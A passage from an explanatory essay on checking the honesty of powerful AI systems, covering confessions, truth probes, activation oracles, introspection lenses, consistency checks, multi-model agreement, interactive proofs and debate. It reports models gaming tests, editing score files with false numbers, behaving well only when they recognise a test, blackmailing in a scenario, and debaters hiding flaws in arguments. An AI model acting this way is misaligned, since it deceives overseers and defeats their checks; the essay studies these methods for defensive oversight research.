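Developers can also ask a system to report on its own conduct. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early version of this, in which developers train models to admit when they have broken instructions or taken unintended shortcuts. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, the company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to do this on request, after it gave its main answer.

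*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model's confession only for honesty and lets the model keep whatever reward it earned for its main answer. Suppose a model is supposed to repair a program but instead changes the test so that the faulty program passes. If admitting this meant losing the reward for passing, the model would have a reason to hide it. With separate rewards, it can keep the first reward and earn another by admitting what it did. Barak and colleagues hypothesize that this will produce very honest confessions.

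The approach seems useful for misconduct that leaves traces. A grader who reads the altered test can see whether the model's confession is accurate. The ministry's problem is harder, because the system would have to admit something like "I said the drug was safe because you would accept that answer", and no grader could check this by reading the trial records. A model might therefore learn to confess only what graders can discover. It would then be an evaluation simulator for confessions. A model also can't confess to a mistake it hasn't detected.

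### Looking for the truth with a probe

As a language model reads and writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. If the model has worked out that an answer is false, the activations may contain that information even when the model labels the answer as true.

A probe is a simple program that looks through a system's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a statement, for signs that the system believes the statement is true. The most common kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and treats a high total as "true". Researchers choose the weights using activations from statements they already know to be true or false.

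Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested probes on models they had trained to give wrong answers on cue. The models answered correctly if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and made a systematic mistake if it contained "Bob". On addition problems, for instance, the models with "Bob" in the prompt accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high, so they rejected 32 + 45 = 77 and accepted 32 + 45 = 87. The researchers trained a quirky model for each combination of 12 kinds of question and eight base models, 96 in total.

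"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" tests probes on models finetuned to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contains the name Bob. The probes were trained only on Alice's prompts, where the truth and the model's output are the same, so a probe could have learned to detect either one. When tested on Bob's prompts, the probes mostly detected the truth. The best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap between a probe that followed Bob's mistakes and one that followed the correct answers.

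The ministry can train a probe only on questions it can answer itself, so it would need a harder test. Mallen and colleagues ran one by training probes on Alice's easiest questions and testing them on Bob's hardest. The best method now recovered 75 per cent of the gap, which means that the probe scores a random true statement higher than a random false one about 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Performance varied a lot by subject. The probe recovered 81 per cent of the gap for addition but only 49 per cent for subtraction.

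They also tried to detect, without finding the right answer, when a model's answers no longer depended on what was true. They recorded the usual pattern of probe scores across the layers for Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the scores for each new question differed from it. In about 95 per cent of pairs containing one hard question with Bob's name and one with Alice's, the scores for Bob's question differed more. The ministry could use an alarm like this to decide which answers to investigate.

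These results are encouraging, but the models were small by current standards, with at most 12 billion parameters, and had no reason to hide anything. Light training had taught them to change their answers when a name appeared. The truth might be harder to find inside a system that had learned to conceal its views.

### Whether the probe has found a belief

The ambiguity that worried Christiano and colleagues also affects the probe. The probe could detect a pattern for "this drug is harmful" or a pattern for "the officials would judge this drug harmful." Either would work equally well on drugs whose effects the officials already know, but only the first would help with the new drug.

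Looking for consistency is one way to avoid depending on people's labels. If a set of numbers represents how likely a statement is, the values for the statement and its negation should add up to about 100 per cent. Mallen and colleagues tested a method that searches for weights with this property. In the test from Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones, it recovered 54 per cent of the gap. When they trained it on all the questions, it recovered only 15 per cent. Consistency also can't distinguish the system's beliefs from the officials' opinions, because those opinions are consistent too. An official who thinks the drug is safe also thinks that "the drug is not safe" is false.

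Philosophers have raised a more basic objection, which is that a pattern can match the truth without being anything like a belief. A barometer reading matches the weather, but the barometer has no opinion about it. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four conditions for calling a pattern belief-like:

- **Accuracy.** It should be right about most things the model is in a position to know.
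- **Coherence.** It should fit together logically, so that a statement and its negation don't both come out true.
- **Uniformity.** It should work in the same way across subjects.
- **Use.** The model should actually rely on it when deciding what to do.

A good test score can establish accuracy on the test questions, but the uneven results for quirky models raise doubts about uniformity. To test whether the model uses the pattern, researchers have to change it and see whether the model's behaviour also changes.

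The quirky models also show why people disagree about what counts as a belief. When a model plays Bob, it rejects 77 as the sum of 32 and 45, but its activations still carry the information that 77 is correct. Friedl and colleagues distinguish theories that treat a belief as an internal representation from theories that define it by how something behaves. The model arguably believes the answer is 77 on the first kind of theory, but this is harder to claim on the second kind while the model is playing Bob.

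The ministry needs to know whether the system uses the pattern that the probe reads, even if it never decides whether that pattern counts as a "belief". Suppose the probe reads "safe" from a pattern left over from early training, while the system bases its forecasts on something else. The probe could be right about every old drug, and its reading for the new one could still be unrelated to what the system expects that drug to do.

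### Questioning the activations

A probe measures only what its makers built it to measure. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer any question about another model's activations. These activation oracles act as interpreters of the other model's internal state, so they aren't oracles in the sense used so far.

The user writes a question with one or more blank positions in it. As the activation oracle processes the question, the program adds the other model's activations at those positions, scaled to match the size of the numbers already there. The oracle then replies in ordinary words. The researchers trained it on about a million examples of three kinds:

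- questions about the instructions a model had received, such as "What is the assistant's tone?"
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true
- predicting the words just before or after the point the activations came from

The activation oracle was then tested on models that had secrets. Twenty of these gave users hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method of reading activations. When a model was following hidden instructions written in code, the oracle identified the instructions 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the best earlier method.

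Methods that don't use a model's internals also did well. The best was to write the beginning of a user's message, such as "The secret is...", and let the model finish it. The activation oracle matched or beat this method on two of the three kinds of secret the researchers tested.

Another test used facts about 100 invented people. The researchers trained models on these facts, gave them only a person's name, and asked the activation oracle for details such as that person's favourite food or sport. The oracle was right about 14 per cent of the time for the openly available models and 35 per cent for Claude Haiku 3.5. The openly available models could answer correctly more than 80 per cent of the time when asked directly. The oracle therefore missed most of what a cooperative model could have said, although the models' knowledge was fragile and may not have been clearly present in the activations.

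Karvonen and colleagues report that the activation oracle often guesses wrong. It wasn't trained to express uncertainty, so it usually gives an answer even when it has little evidence. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, add that its answers can be too vague to be wrong. They also describe text inversion, in which the oracle can use the activations to reconstruct what the other model was reading, then answer from its own reading of that text. In the ministry's case, it would recover the trial report from the activations and give its own assessment of the drug, which the officials might mistake for the system's.

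To discourage this, Bauer and colleagues wrote new training questions. They split a model's chain of thought in two and asked about the second part, choosing questions that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be answerable from its activations. With this and other changes, the oracle's overall score rose from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance level. They call the gain in capability marginal but say the oracle became much easier to use.

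They also found a cheap way to filter out bad answers, which is to ask the same question ten times and keep the answer only if at least eight replies agree. On a secret-word test, this had the following effect per 1,000 questions:

| | Questions answered | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer | 1,000 | 466 | 534 |
| Only answers that at least eight of ten replies agree on | 194 | 183 | 11 |

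Answers that pass the filter are much more reliable, but the ministry would get no answer to four out of five questions. The filter also misses errors that are the same in every reply. If the activation oracle has learned to describe every drug trial in the same misleading way, all ten replies will agree.

Bauer and colleagues think activation oracles are most promising for systems that do much of their reasoning without writing it down. For many current models, a person can learn as much by reading the chain of thought. The ministry would most need such a tool when questioning a superintelligence with an unreadable working language, but the superintelligence's makers would have few verified answers to train the tool on.

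### What a system can report about itself

Asking a system about its own thinking would be simpler than building a second model to interpret it. But people are often wrong about why they did something, and a machine may not do better. Karvonen and colleagues cite two hopeful findings. Lindsey (2025) found that language models can sometimes notice when researchers have altered their activations and name the concept that was added. Li and colleagues found that models explain their own internal workings better than a different model does.

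*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic researchers in July 2026, investigates which of a model's internal representations it can talk about. The researchers used a method called the Jacobian lens, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer of the model they calculated

J = E[∂h_final / ∂h],

where h is the model's internal state at that layer, h_final is its state at the last layer for the same word or a later one, and E is an average over positions in 1,000 sample texts. J describes how a small change in the present state would typically affect what the model says now or later. By applying J to a state, the researchers get a ranked list of words that the state makes the model more inclined to say. The averaging is there to pick out concepts the model could talk about in many situations, whether or not it is about to mention them.

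When researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it, "soccer" was high on the list just before it answered "soccer". When they replaced the soccer pattern with an equally strong rugby pattern, the model said it had been thinking of rugby. This shows that the model's report depends on the pattern, which a probe does not show.

They then divided the model's representation of each concept into two parts. One part was a combination of a few of the patterns found by the lens, and the other was everything else. The first part typically accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the representation's variance. But when they swapped one concept's first part for another's, the new concept appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the second part at the same strength did this in only 5 per cent.

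Injecting thoughts gave similar results. The researchers told the model that they might have planted a thought in its activations and asked what it noticed. When they added the pattern for "lightning" while it read the question, it usually reported lightning. Adding only the part of a concept outside the reportable patterns rarely produced a report, even at several times the strength.

A report can also sound like introspection when there is nothing unusual to find. In one test, the researchers didn't plant a thought, but they wrote the start of the model's reply so that it claimed to have detected one. The model's most likely next word was "elephant". The lens had shown "elephant" while the model was reading the question, so the answer did reflect something inside the model, but the claim that someone had planted the thought was false.

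These reportable patterns also matter for reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The model answers 8 without mentioning spiders, but "spider" appears in the lens. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. When they removed the most active reportable patterns, the model still wrote fluently, but its score on multi-step problems fell almost to zero. So when a model describes its deliberate reasoning, it may well be drawing on the same representations it reasons with.

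Much of the model's other processing is not reportable. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" among the reportable patterns. The model said French when asked to name the language, but when asked to continue the passage, it continued it in fluent Spanish. A superintelligence might similarly have learned to recognise dangerous molecules in a way that affected its recommendations but not its explanations of them. It could sincerely tell the ministry that it saw no sign of danger while it steered its own research away from the drug.

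Asking a direct question can help with this. When the model only had to predict the next word, it chose an adjective where the grammar required one, but "adjective" didn't appear in the lens. When the researchers asked which part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared and the model answered correctly. So the ministry may learn more by asking the system directly about the liver, the heart and the next generation than by asking for its general impression.

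Anthropic has also used the lens to look for things its models don't mention. In a test of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would blackmail an executive, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. The model never blackmailed anyone in the normal test, but it sometimes did when the researchers suppressed the patterns for words like these. This suggests that it had behaved well partly because it recognised a test. In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 edited a score file to improve its results instead of improving the system it was working on. The lens showed "manipulation" as it wrote the false numbers.

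Single words need interpretation, however. "Manipulation" could reflect an intention to deceive or just describe what the model was doing to the file. The lens also picks out only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, and a superintelligence's reason for calling a drug safe might not fit into any human word. The researchers consider the lens approximate and incomplete.

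Checking a system with the lens could also become less informative if developers trained systems to pass the check. The same researchers trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Afterwards, words such as "honest" appeared in the lens even when nobody interrupted, and the model behaved better. Suppressing those patterns removed most of the improvement, so in this case the words reflected a real change in behaviour. But if developers penalised a system whenever the lens showed "fake", it might stop faking, or it might learn to fake using representations that the lens doesn't pick up.

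### What an alarm is worth

Suppose one of these methods eventually becomes a good lie detector. It flags 95 per cent of lies and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest answers. The ministry uses it on 10,000 answers, of which 1 per cent are lies.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest answers | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or about 16 per cent, are correct. The detector wrongly flags only 5 per cent of honest answers, but there are so many honest answers that false alarms outnumber the lies it catches by more than five to one. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to just under 1 per cent.

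The detector is still useful. An answer it flags is about 16 times as likely to be a lie as an answer picked at random, and the officials have to investigate 590 answers instead of 10,000. Only about one in 1,900 of the answers it does not flag is a lie.

A second detector with the same error rates would help a great deal if the two made their mistakes independently. About 115 answers would then set off both, and 78 per cent of those would be lies. If both detectors were probes trained on the same old drugs, they would probably make many of the same mistakes, and the second would add little. Mallen and colleagues similarly point out that a method of reading a model's knowledge can be useful even if it is no more accurate than other sources, as long as it makes different mistakes.

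The 1 per cent figure may not apply to the drug question. An evaluation simulator answers honestly wherever its graders would know the truth, so its dishonest answers are concentrated among the questions the graders can't check. If a fifth of the answers to those questions were dishonest, an alarm would be correct 83 per cent of the time, and about one in 77 of the answers that passed would be dishonest.

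The 95 per cent detection rate may not apply either. Developers can measure it only on lies they know about, such as those told by models they have trained to lie. If a superintelligence's lies differed from these, the detector might raise an alarm for only 5 per cent of them, the same rate as for honest answers. The ministry would then learn nothing from whether the detector raised an alarm, but the detector would still score 95 per cent in the developers' tests.

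## Checking answers the questioner cannot verify directly

Even a perfect lie detector would show only that the system believes its answer, and the belief could be mistaken. The ministry therefore needs to check whether the answer is correct, preferably with a method that can catch both mistakes and lies. Some checks take an afternoon, while others need a second AI and a lot of mathematics.

### Questions with known answers

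The easiest check is to ask the system questions the ministry can already answer. If the system answers falsely 1 per cent of the time, at random, there is about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) that it will give at least one false answer in 300 such questions. If it answers falsely one time in 1,000, the ministry needs about 3,000 questions for the same chance of catching it.

These figures hold only if the false answers are random. An evaluation simulator would pass a test of 300 or 300,000 questions, and so would a system that lied only about the new drug.

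A participant in *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?* proposed this test, reasoning that the oracle never knows whether a question is a test or a real request. But a superintelligence that had read the medical literature could guess that the ministry already knows about aspirin, and so recognise a question about it as a test. Suppose it lies on 1 per cent of the questions it takes to be real, and recognises nine tests out of ten. It would then lie on only one test question in 1,000, and the ministry would need 3,000 test questions instead of 300. If it recognised every test, no number of test questions would be enough.

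The ministry could make its tests harder to recognise by keeping the results of a trial secret and asking the system to predict them. It could also choose what to check after the answers arrive. For example, it could ask 1,000 questions that would each take a laboratory a week to settle, then pay to check 300 of the answers at random. If ten of the 1,000 answers were false, this would catch at least one of them about 97 per cent of the time. The system could not safely lie about anything a laboratory can settle, but it would be able to distinguish those questions from questions about what happens in year fifteen, which no laboratory can settle.

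### Consistency

The ministry can catch some false answers without knowing the true ones. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is false. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr used this idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) to test AI systems on tasks where people can't easily judge the answers. They found a chess engine that gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions, and an AI judge that granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to his criminal record. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would get better and then worse, which a record can't do.

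The rules of probability provide many such tests for the drug:

- **Longer periods can't be safer.** If the system gives an 8 per cent chance of more than 10,000 deaths within ten years and a 5 per cent chance of more than 10,000 within twenty, it has contradicted itself.
- **The parts must add up.** Suppose a tenth of patients carry a certain gene, and the system puts the risk of liver damage at 3 per cent for them and 0.1 per cent for everyone else. The overall risk must then be 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.39 per cent. If the system says 0.2 per cent, at least one of its figures is wrong.

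The ministry could put these questions to separate copies of the system, as detectives question suspects in separate rooms. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes a version of this for debating AIs that shift the meaning of their words when it suits them. A copy of the AI is saved whenever it makes a statement, and its opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know how the argument has gone since then, so it can't tell which meaning would be most convenient.

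However, copies can tell the same lie without communicating. Suppose the system takes its model of the drug, removes the harm that appears in year fifteen, and answers every question from the edited model. Its answers will be consistent because they all come from one coherent model, and each copy can make the same edit on its own. Honest mistakes can be consistent too. If the trial records leave out the sick patients, the system may underestimate every risk and still give answers that agree with each other.

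Consistency checks are most useful when they connect the drug's future effects to something measurable now. If the drug harms patients by slowly depositing a substance in the heart, a system that hides the harm must also misstate how fast the substance builds up or what it does to heart cells. A laboratory could measure both within months. A superintelligence would presumably choose the lie that contradicted the fewest measurable facts, so the ministry should ask about as many measurable facts as it can.

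### Several systems

Bostrom suggested building several oracles, each with slightly different code and information, and showing people an answer only if all the oracles agree. Their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct if they tend to make the same mistakes. The table shows the effect of different correlations between the errors of two oracles that each answer 10 per cent of yes-or-no questions wrongly.

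| Correlation between errors | Systems agree | Both are wrong | Share of agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 82% | 1% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 5.5% | 6% |
| 1 (identical) | 100% | 10% | 10% |

The systems agree most often when their agreement provides the least evidence that an answer is right. An official might be reassured if two systems agreed on every question, even though she would have learned nothing from the second one.

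In practice, models do make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. If models picked at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question, they would match a third of the time. The study found that they matched more often than that, and substantially more often when they shared a developer or an underlying design. More accurate models also matched more often, which weakens the case for using better models to check each other. This may be partly because some wrong answers are nearly right, so good models tend to choose them.

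The ministry would do best to use systems from different developers, with different training data and different graders. Two evaluation simulators trained by the same graders would both give the answer those graders expect. Even very different systems might lie in the same way if they all stood to gain from the drug's approval. Disagreement is more informative than agreement, since two systems that give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question can't both be right.

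The ministry can also question several systems and reward each one's answers based on how they compare with the others' answers. Economists call this peer prediction, and developed it for surveys where nobody can check the replies. In the Bayesian truth serum of 2004, for example, people give their own answer and guess how others will answer, and are rewarded for answers that are more common than people guessed.

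*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models. One model, the source, answers a question. An expert model then predicts what a third model, the target, will report. The source's score depends on how much its answer improves that prediction, so nobody needs to know the correct answer to calculate it. Suppose the question is about a drug's side effects, and the expert gives a 50 per cent chance that the target will report liver damage, then raises this to 80 per cent after reading the source's answer. With a logarithmic score, the source gains log₂(0.8/0.5) = 0.68 points if the target does report liver damage, and loses 1.32 points if it doesn't.

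The paper presents the method as resistant to deception by strong models. This is plausible if the other models mostly tell the truth, because knowing the truth then helps predict what they will report. But if all the models say what officials want to hear, a source that does the same will also help the expert predict the target.

### Interactive proofs

An interactive proof can expose even a lie that is consistent and shared by every available system. Suppose patients are at risk from the drug if they carry gene A, gene B or both. An official wants to know how many of the four combinations of these genes put a patient at risk. She could count them and get three, but with 100 genes there would be about 10³⁰ combinations, far too many to count.

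Let a be 1 if the patient carries gene A and 0 if not, and define b in the same way for gene B. The formula

f(a, b) = a + b − ab

equals 1 for patients at risk and 0 for everyone else. The official can also put other numbers into the formula, such as 37, although they have no medical meaning. This lets her catch a system that understates the total:

1. The system claims that two combinations are at risk.
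2. The official asks for a formula for f(a, 0) + f(a, 1), the number at risk for each value of a. The correct formula is a + 1, which gives 1 for a = 0 and 2 for a = 1, a total of three. To support its claim of two, the system sends a false formula, 2a.
3. The official picks a random whole number from 0 to 100, say 37, and puts it in place of a. According to the system's formula, f(37, 0) + f(37, 1) is 74. It is really 38.
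4. She asks for a formula for f(37, b). The correct one is 37 − 36b, which would give a total of 38. The system needs 74, so it says that f(37, b) is 37 whatever b is.
5. She picks another random number, say 52, and works out f(37, 52) herself. It is 37 + 52 − 37 × 52 = −1,835, not 37, so she rejects the claim.

The official accepts only formulas that describe straight lines. A false line can cross the true one only once, so the chance that a random number fails to expose the lie is at most 1 in 101. Over both rounds, a lie goes undetected at most about 2 per cent of the time, and the official can make this as unlikely as she wants by choosing random numbers from a wider range. The system must send each formula before it knows the next random number, so the method fails if the system can predict her choices.

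With 100 genes and a formula that is just as simple in each of them, the official needs 100 rounds and one calculation at the end. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by several other computer scientists, proved that the problems with interactive proofs are exactly the problems in PSPACE, the class described earlier that includes Hex. Computer scientists write this as IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs. The result doesn't guarantee that any real machine is powerful enough to play the prover.

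Most of the ministry's questions don't have this form. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) notes that early work on supervising stronger AIs assumed the question was a PSPACE-complete problem, and that the field generally assumes it belongs to some level of the polynomial hierarchy, a family of problems inside PSPACE. In both cases, a precise rule already determines the right answer. The official's rule was "gene A or gene B", and her exchange with the system couldn't show whether that rule was medically correct. The paper argues that learning should be central to theories of oversight. This seems right for medicine, where people learn the rules from patients.

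### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed using an opponent to find the lie. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, debate as follows:

1. Both see the question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who gave the most useful true information.
5. One AI's gain is the other's loss.

Suppose Alice says the drug is safe for the liver and Bob says it isn't. Alice points to normal liver tests at the end of the trial. Bob replies that twelve patients with abnormal tests dropped out in week nine. The judge can now look up those twelve patients instead of reading the whole trial record.

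Irving and colleagues intend debate mainly as a way to train AIs. If the training works, Alice learns to open with an answer she can defend, and the ministry can read that answer without holding a debate. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Suppose Alice and Bob debate before a judge how many prime numbers there are below 1,000. There are 168, but Alice says 169. She must then say how many are below 500 and how many are above, and she says 95 and 74. Bob knows there are only 73 above 500, so he challenges that half. Alice splits it in two, and Bob again challenges the half with the false count. After about ten rounds a single number remains, perhaps 713, and Alice has to claim it is prime. The judge divides it by 23, gets 31, and declares Bob the winner. Doubling the range would add only one round.

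Irving and colleagues prove that if both sides play perfectly, a judge with limited computing power can use debate to settle any problem in PSPACE. An interactive proof with one AI can also settle these problems, but someone must first turn the question into formulas. A debate can take place in ordinary language, as long as the judge can decide the small point that remains at the end. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy, because real AIs have limited computing power and human judges make mistakes.

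A debate also can't supply missing facts. Debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. Alice and Bob can argue about what the trial records imply for year fifteen, but the judge can't look up what happened that year.

A debater might manipulate the ministry even when the verdict is correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a debater can help the judge reach the right verdict while framing true evidence to influence how she interprets it. Alice might win by showing that the drug is safer than the old one, using examples chosen to make the officials lose confidence in a useful vaccine as well.

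### Arguments whose flaws nobody can find

Bob could catch Alice's false count only because he knew which half contained the error. Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people in both roles, mostly on physics questions, and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

In one example, an honest and a dishonest debater argue about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know that this one isn't. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but to say which, the honest debater would need to know something about the factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them.

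Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is hard. They worry more about ordinary arguments that a debater builds from many plausible claims. A debater might pick ten independent claims, each of which is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if the answer is wrong. If the answer is wrong, the chance that all ten claims are true is less than one in 1,000. At least one is then almost certainly false, but the debater may not know which.

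Sound arguments can look much like flawed ones. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, checking 100 at random finds the error only 10 per cent of the time. The ministry's officials could find that every step they check is correct while two AIs disagree about whether the argument is likely to contain a mistake. When Barnes and Christiano laid out an honest argument about physics, they had around 30 steps before they were halfway through. The judge often needed to be at least 99 per cent confident about individual steps, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

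This matters for a superintelligence because its reasons for an answer may be very different from any a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a calculation can be short in a form the AI can judge but far too long to write out in a form people can judge. A cardiologist may recognise a dangerous heart rhythm at a glance but need an hour to justify the diagnosis to a layperson. If the system needed a million years to justify its answer, it could know the truth about the drug and still lose the debate.

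### The prover and the estimator

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob doesn't have to find the error. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then chooses one and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that smaller claim until they reach a question that a person can judge. Alice earns rewards along the way for correctly predicting how Bob's estimates will change, and at the end for correctly predicting how they differ from the human judgement.

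Suppose Alice's argument has ten parts, one of which is false, and neither AI knows which. Bob gives each part a 90 per cent chance of being true. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she breaks that part down in the same way, his next estimate is off by about 1 point, so she gains very little from an argument whose error nobody can find.

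However, Alice can also lose with a sound argument. Suppose the argument has 100 steps that must all be true, and Bob gives each one a 99 per cent chance. If he treats the steps as independent, he gets only a 37 per cent chance that the conclusion is true, although each of his figures is off by only 1 point. Alice knows that he is wrong but can't point to a large error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this drawback because the rules can't distinguish her argument from a false one of the same kind.

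The guarantee that an honest Alice can win therefore holds only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most an ε chance of changing, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing. Suppose the ministry will believe that a drug works if most published studies say so, and two-thirds of them do. Reversing the conclusion would require overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. If only 50 studies out of 99 were favourable, overturning any one of them would be enough, and ρ would be 50.

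The guarantee also depends on other assumptions:

- Alice can find a stable argument and knows whether each of its parts is true.
- Bob can use more computing power than Alice. The limit on how much he may need contains a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of parts at each step. This factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten.
- The human judgements at the end are correct.
- Training settles into a state in which Bob gives the best response to Alice's strategy.

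If these conditions hold, Alice correctly answers nearly all questions of the kind used in training, but the drug question could still be one of the exceptions. A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which had defined stability incorrectly.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler set of rules with a guarantee for each individual question. Bob can object that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses if he is right. If he doesn't object, he picks one of her supporting claims at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of her argument, and they debate that claim next.

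Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the studies support the drug when most of them don't. She must be lying about at least a sixth of all the studies, so a random choice among those she calls favourable will land on a lie at least a quarter of the time. If the debate goes through three such levels, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of picking a false claim at every level. About 190 debates would give him a 95 per cent chance of catching Alice. If the argument had 99 studies at each level, checking every claim at the bottom would mean checking 970,299 claims.

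Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules that use human judgement only for yes-or-no verdicts can do substantially better. Their rules still can't help with a question people can't judge. An argument for the drug's safety might rest on the single claim that nothing new happens after year three. That argument is stable, because Bob knows exactly which claim to attack, but the debate then ends with a claim the judge has no evidence about.

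### Experiments with weaker judges

In the first test of debate, Irving and colleagues had two programs reveal pixels from a handwritten digit to a simple image classifier. With six pixels, the classifier was right 88.9 per cent of the time, up from 59.4 per cent without a debate. Later experiments with language models and people had less consistent results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate has helped when debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

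Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading the debate. The results below for AI judges come from tests in which the researchers assigned them no initial beliefs.

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|
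| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

All of these changes except Claude Sonnet 4's were statistically significant. The result for people is encouraging, but about half of their gain may not reflect better understanding. Guessing would have been right half the time, so a debate that merely confused everyone would have raised their score from 41 to 50 per cent. The score of people who heard from a single AI adviser, which might be arguing for either statement, fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

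Combining several people's votes and giving more weight to confident ones raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Panels of AI judges gained little from having seven members instead of three. When all the members were copies of one model, those in the minority gave up correct views more often than they corrected mistaken ones.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of AI models on programming and logic problems. In each pair, the stronger model proposed a solution, another copy of it acted as a critic and agreed or disagreed, and the weaker model judged. Adding the critic helped in three of the five pairs, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of only summarising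 them. Letting the proposer and critic answer each other's arguments made no measurable difference.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate as intended, to train a model. They rewarded the model for solutions to maths problems that a weaker model judged correct. Without a critic, the model learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level. Rewarding the model for answers that were actually correct gave an accuracy of 77.3 per cent.

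This worked only because Kenton and colleagues limited the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long ones. Officials have weaknesses too, and a superintelligence would probably find some that nobody had thought to guard against.

A weak judge might do better when the AIs work together than when they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a method in which two AI advisers resolve their disagreements step by step. The collaborative method did 6.3 per cent better on average with the weakest judge, but 3.7 and 2.8 per cent worse with stronger ones. A judge facing a superintelligence would be weak by comparison, so collaboration might help, but advisers who agree might both be wrong.

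None of these debaters was close to superintelligent. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and others that compared four methods of overseeing stronger AIs. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method became less successful as the gap grew.

### Which parts of the drug question each check covers

The ministry can break its question into parts and choose a check for each.

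| Check | What it could establish about the drug | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers | How well the system predicts the results of a trial the ministry has kept secret | Lies about things the system knows nobody can check |
| Consistency | Whether its forecasts for different periods and groups of patients fit together | A false account that is coherent |
| Several systems | Whether systems with different makers and data expect the same side effects | Mistakes or motives they have in common |
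| Interactive proof | What a stated model of the drug's risks implies for an enormous number of gene combinations | Errors in the model |
| Debate | Whether the trial evidence supports the claim that the drug is safe for the liver | Missing evidence, mistakes by the judge, and true claims that have only delicate arguments |

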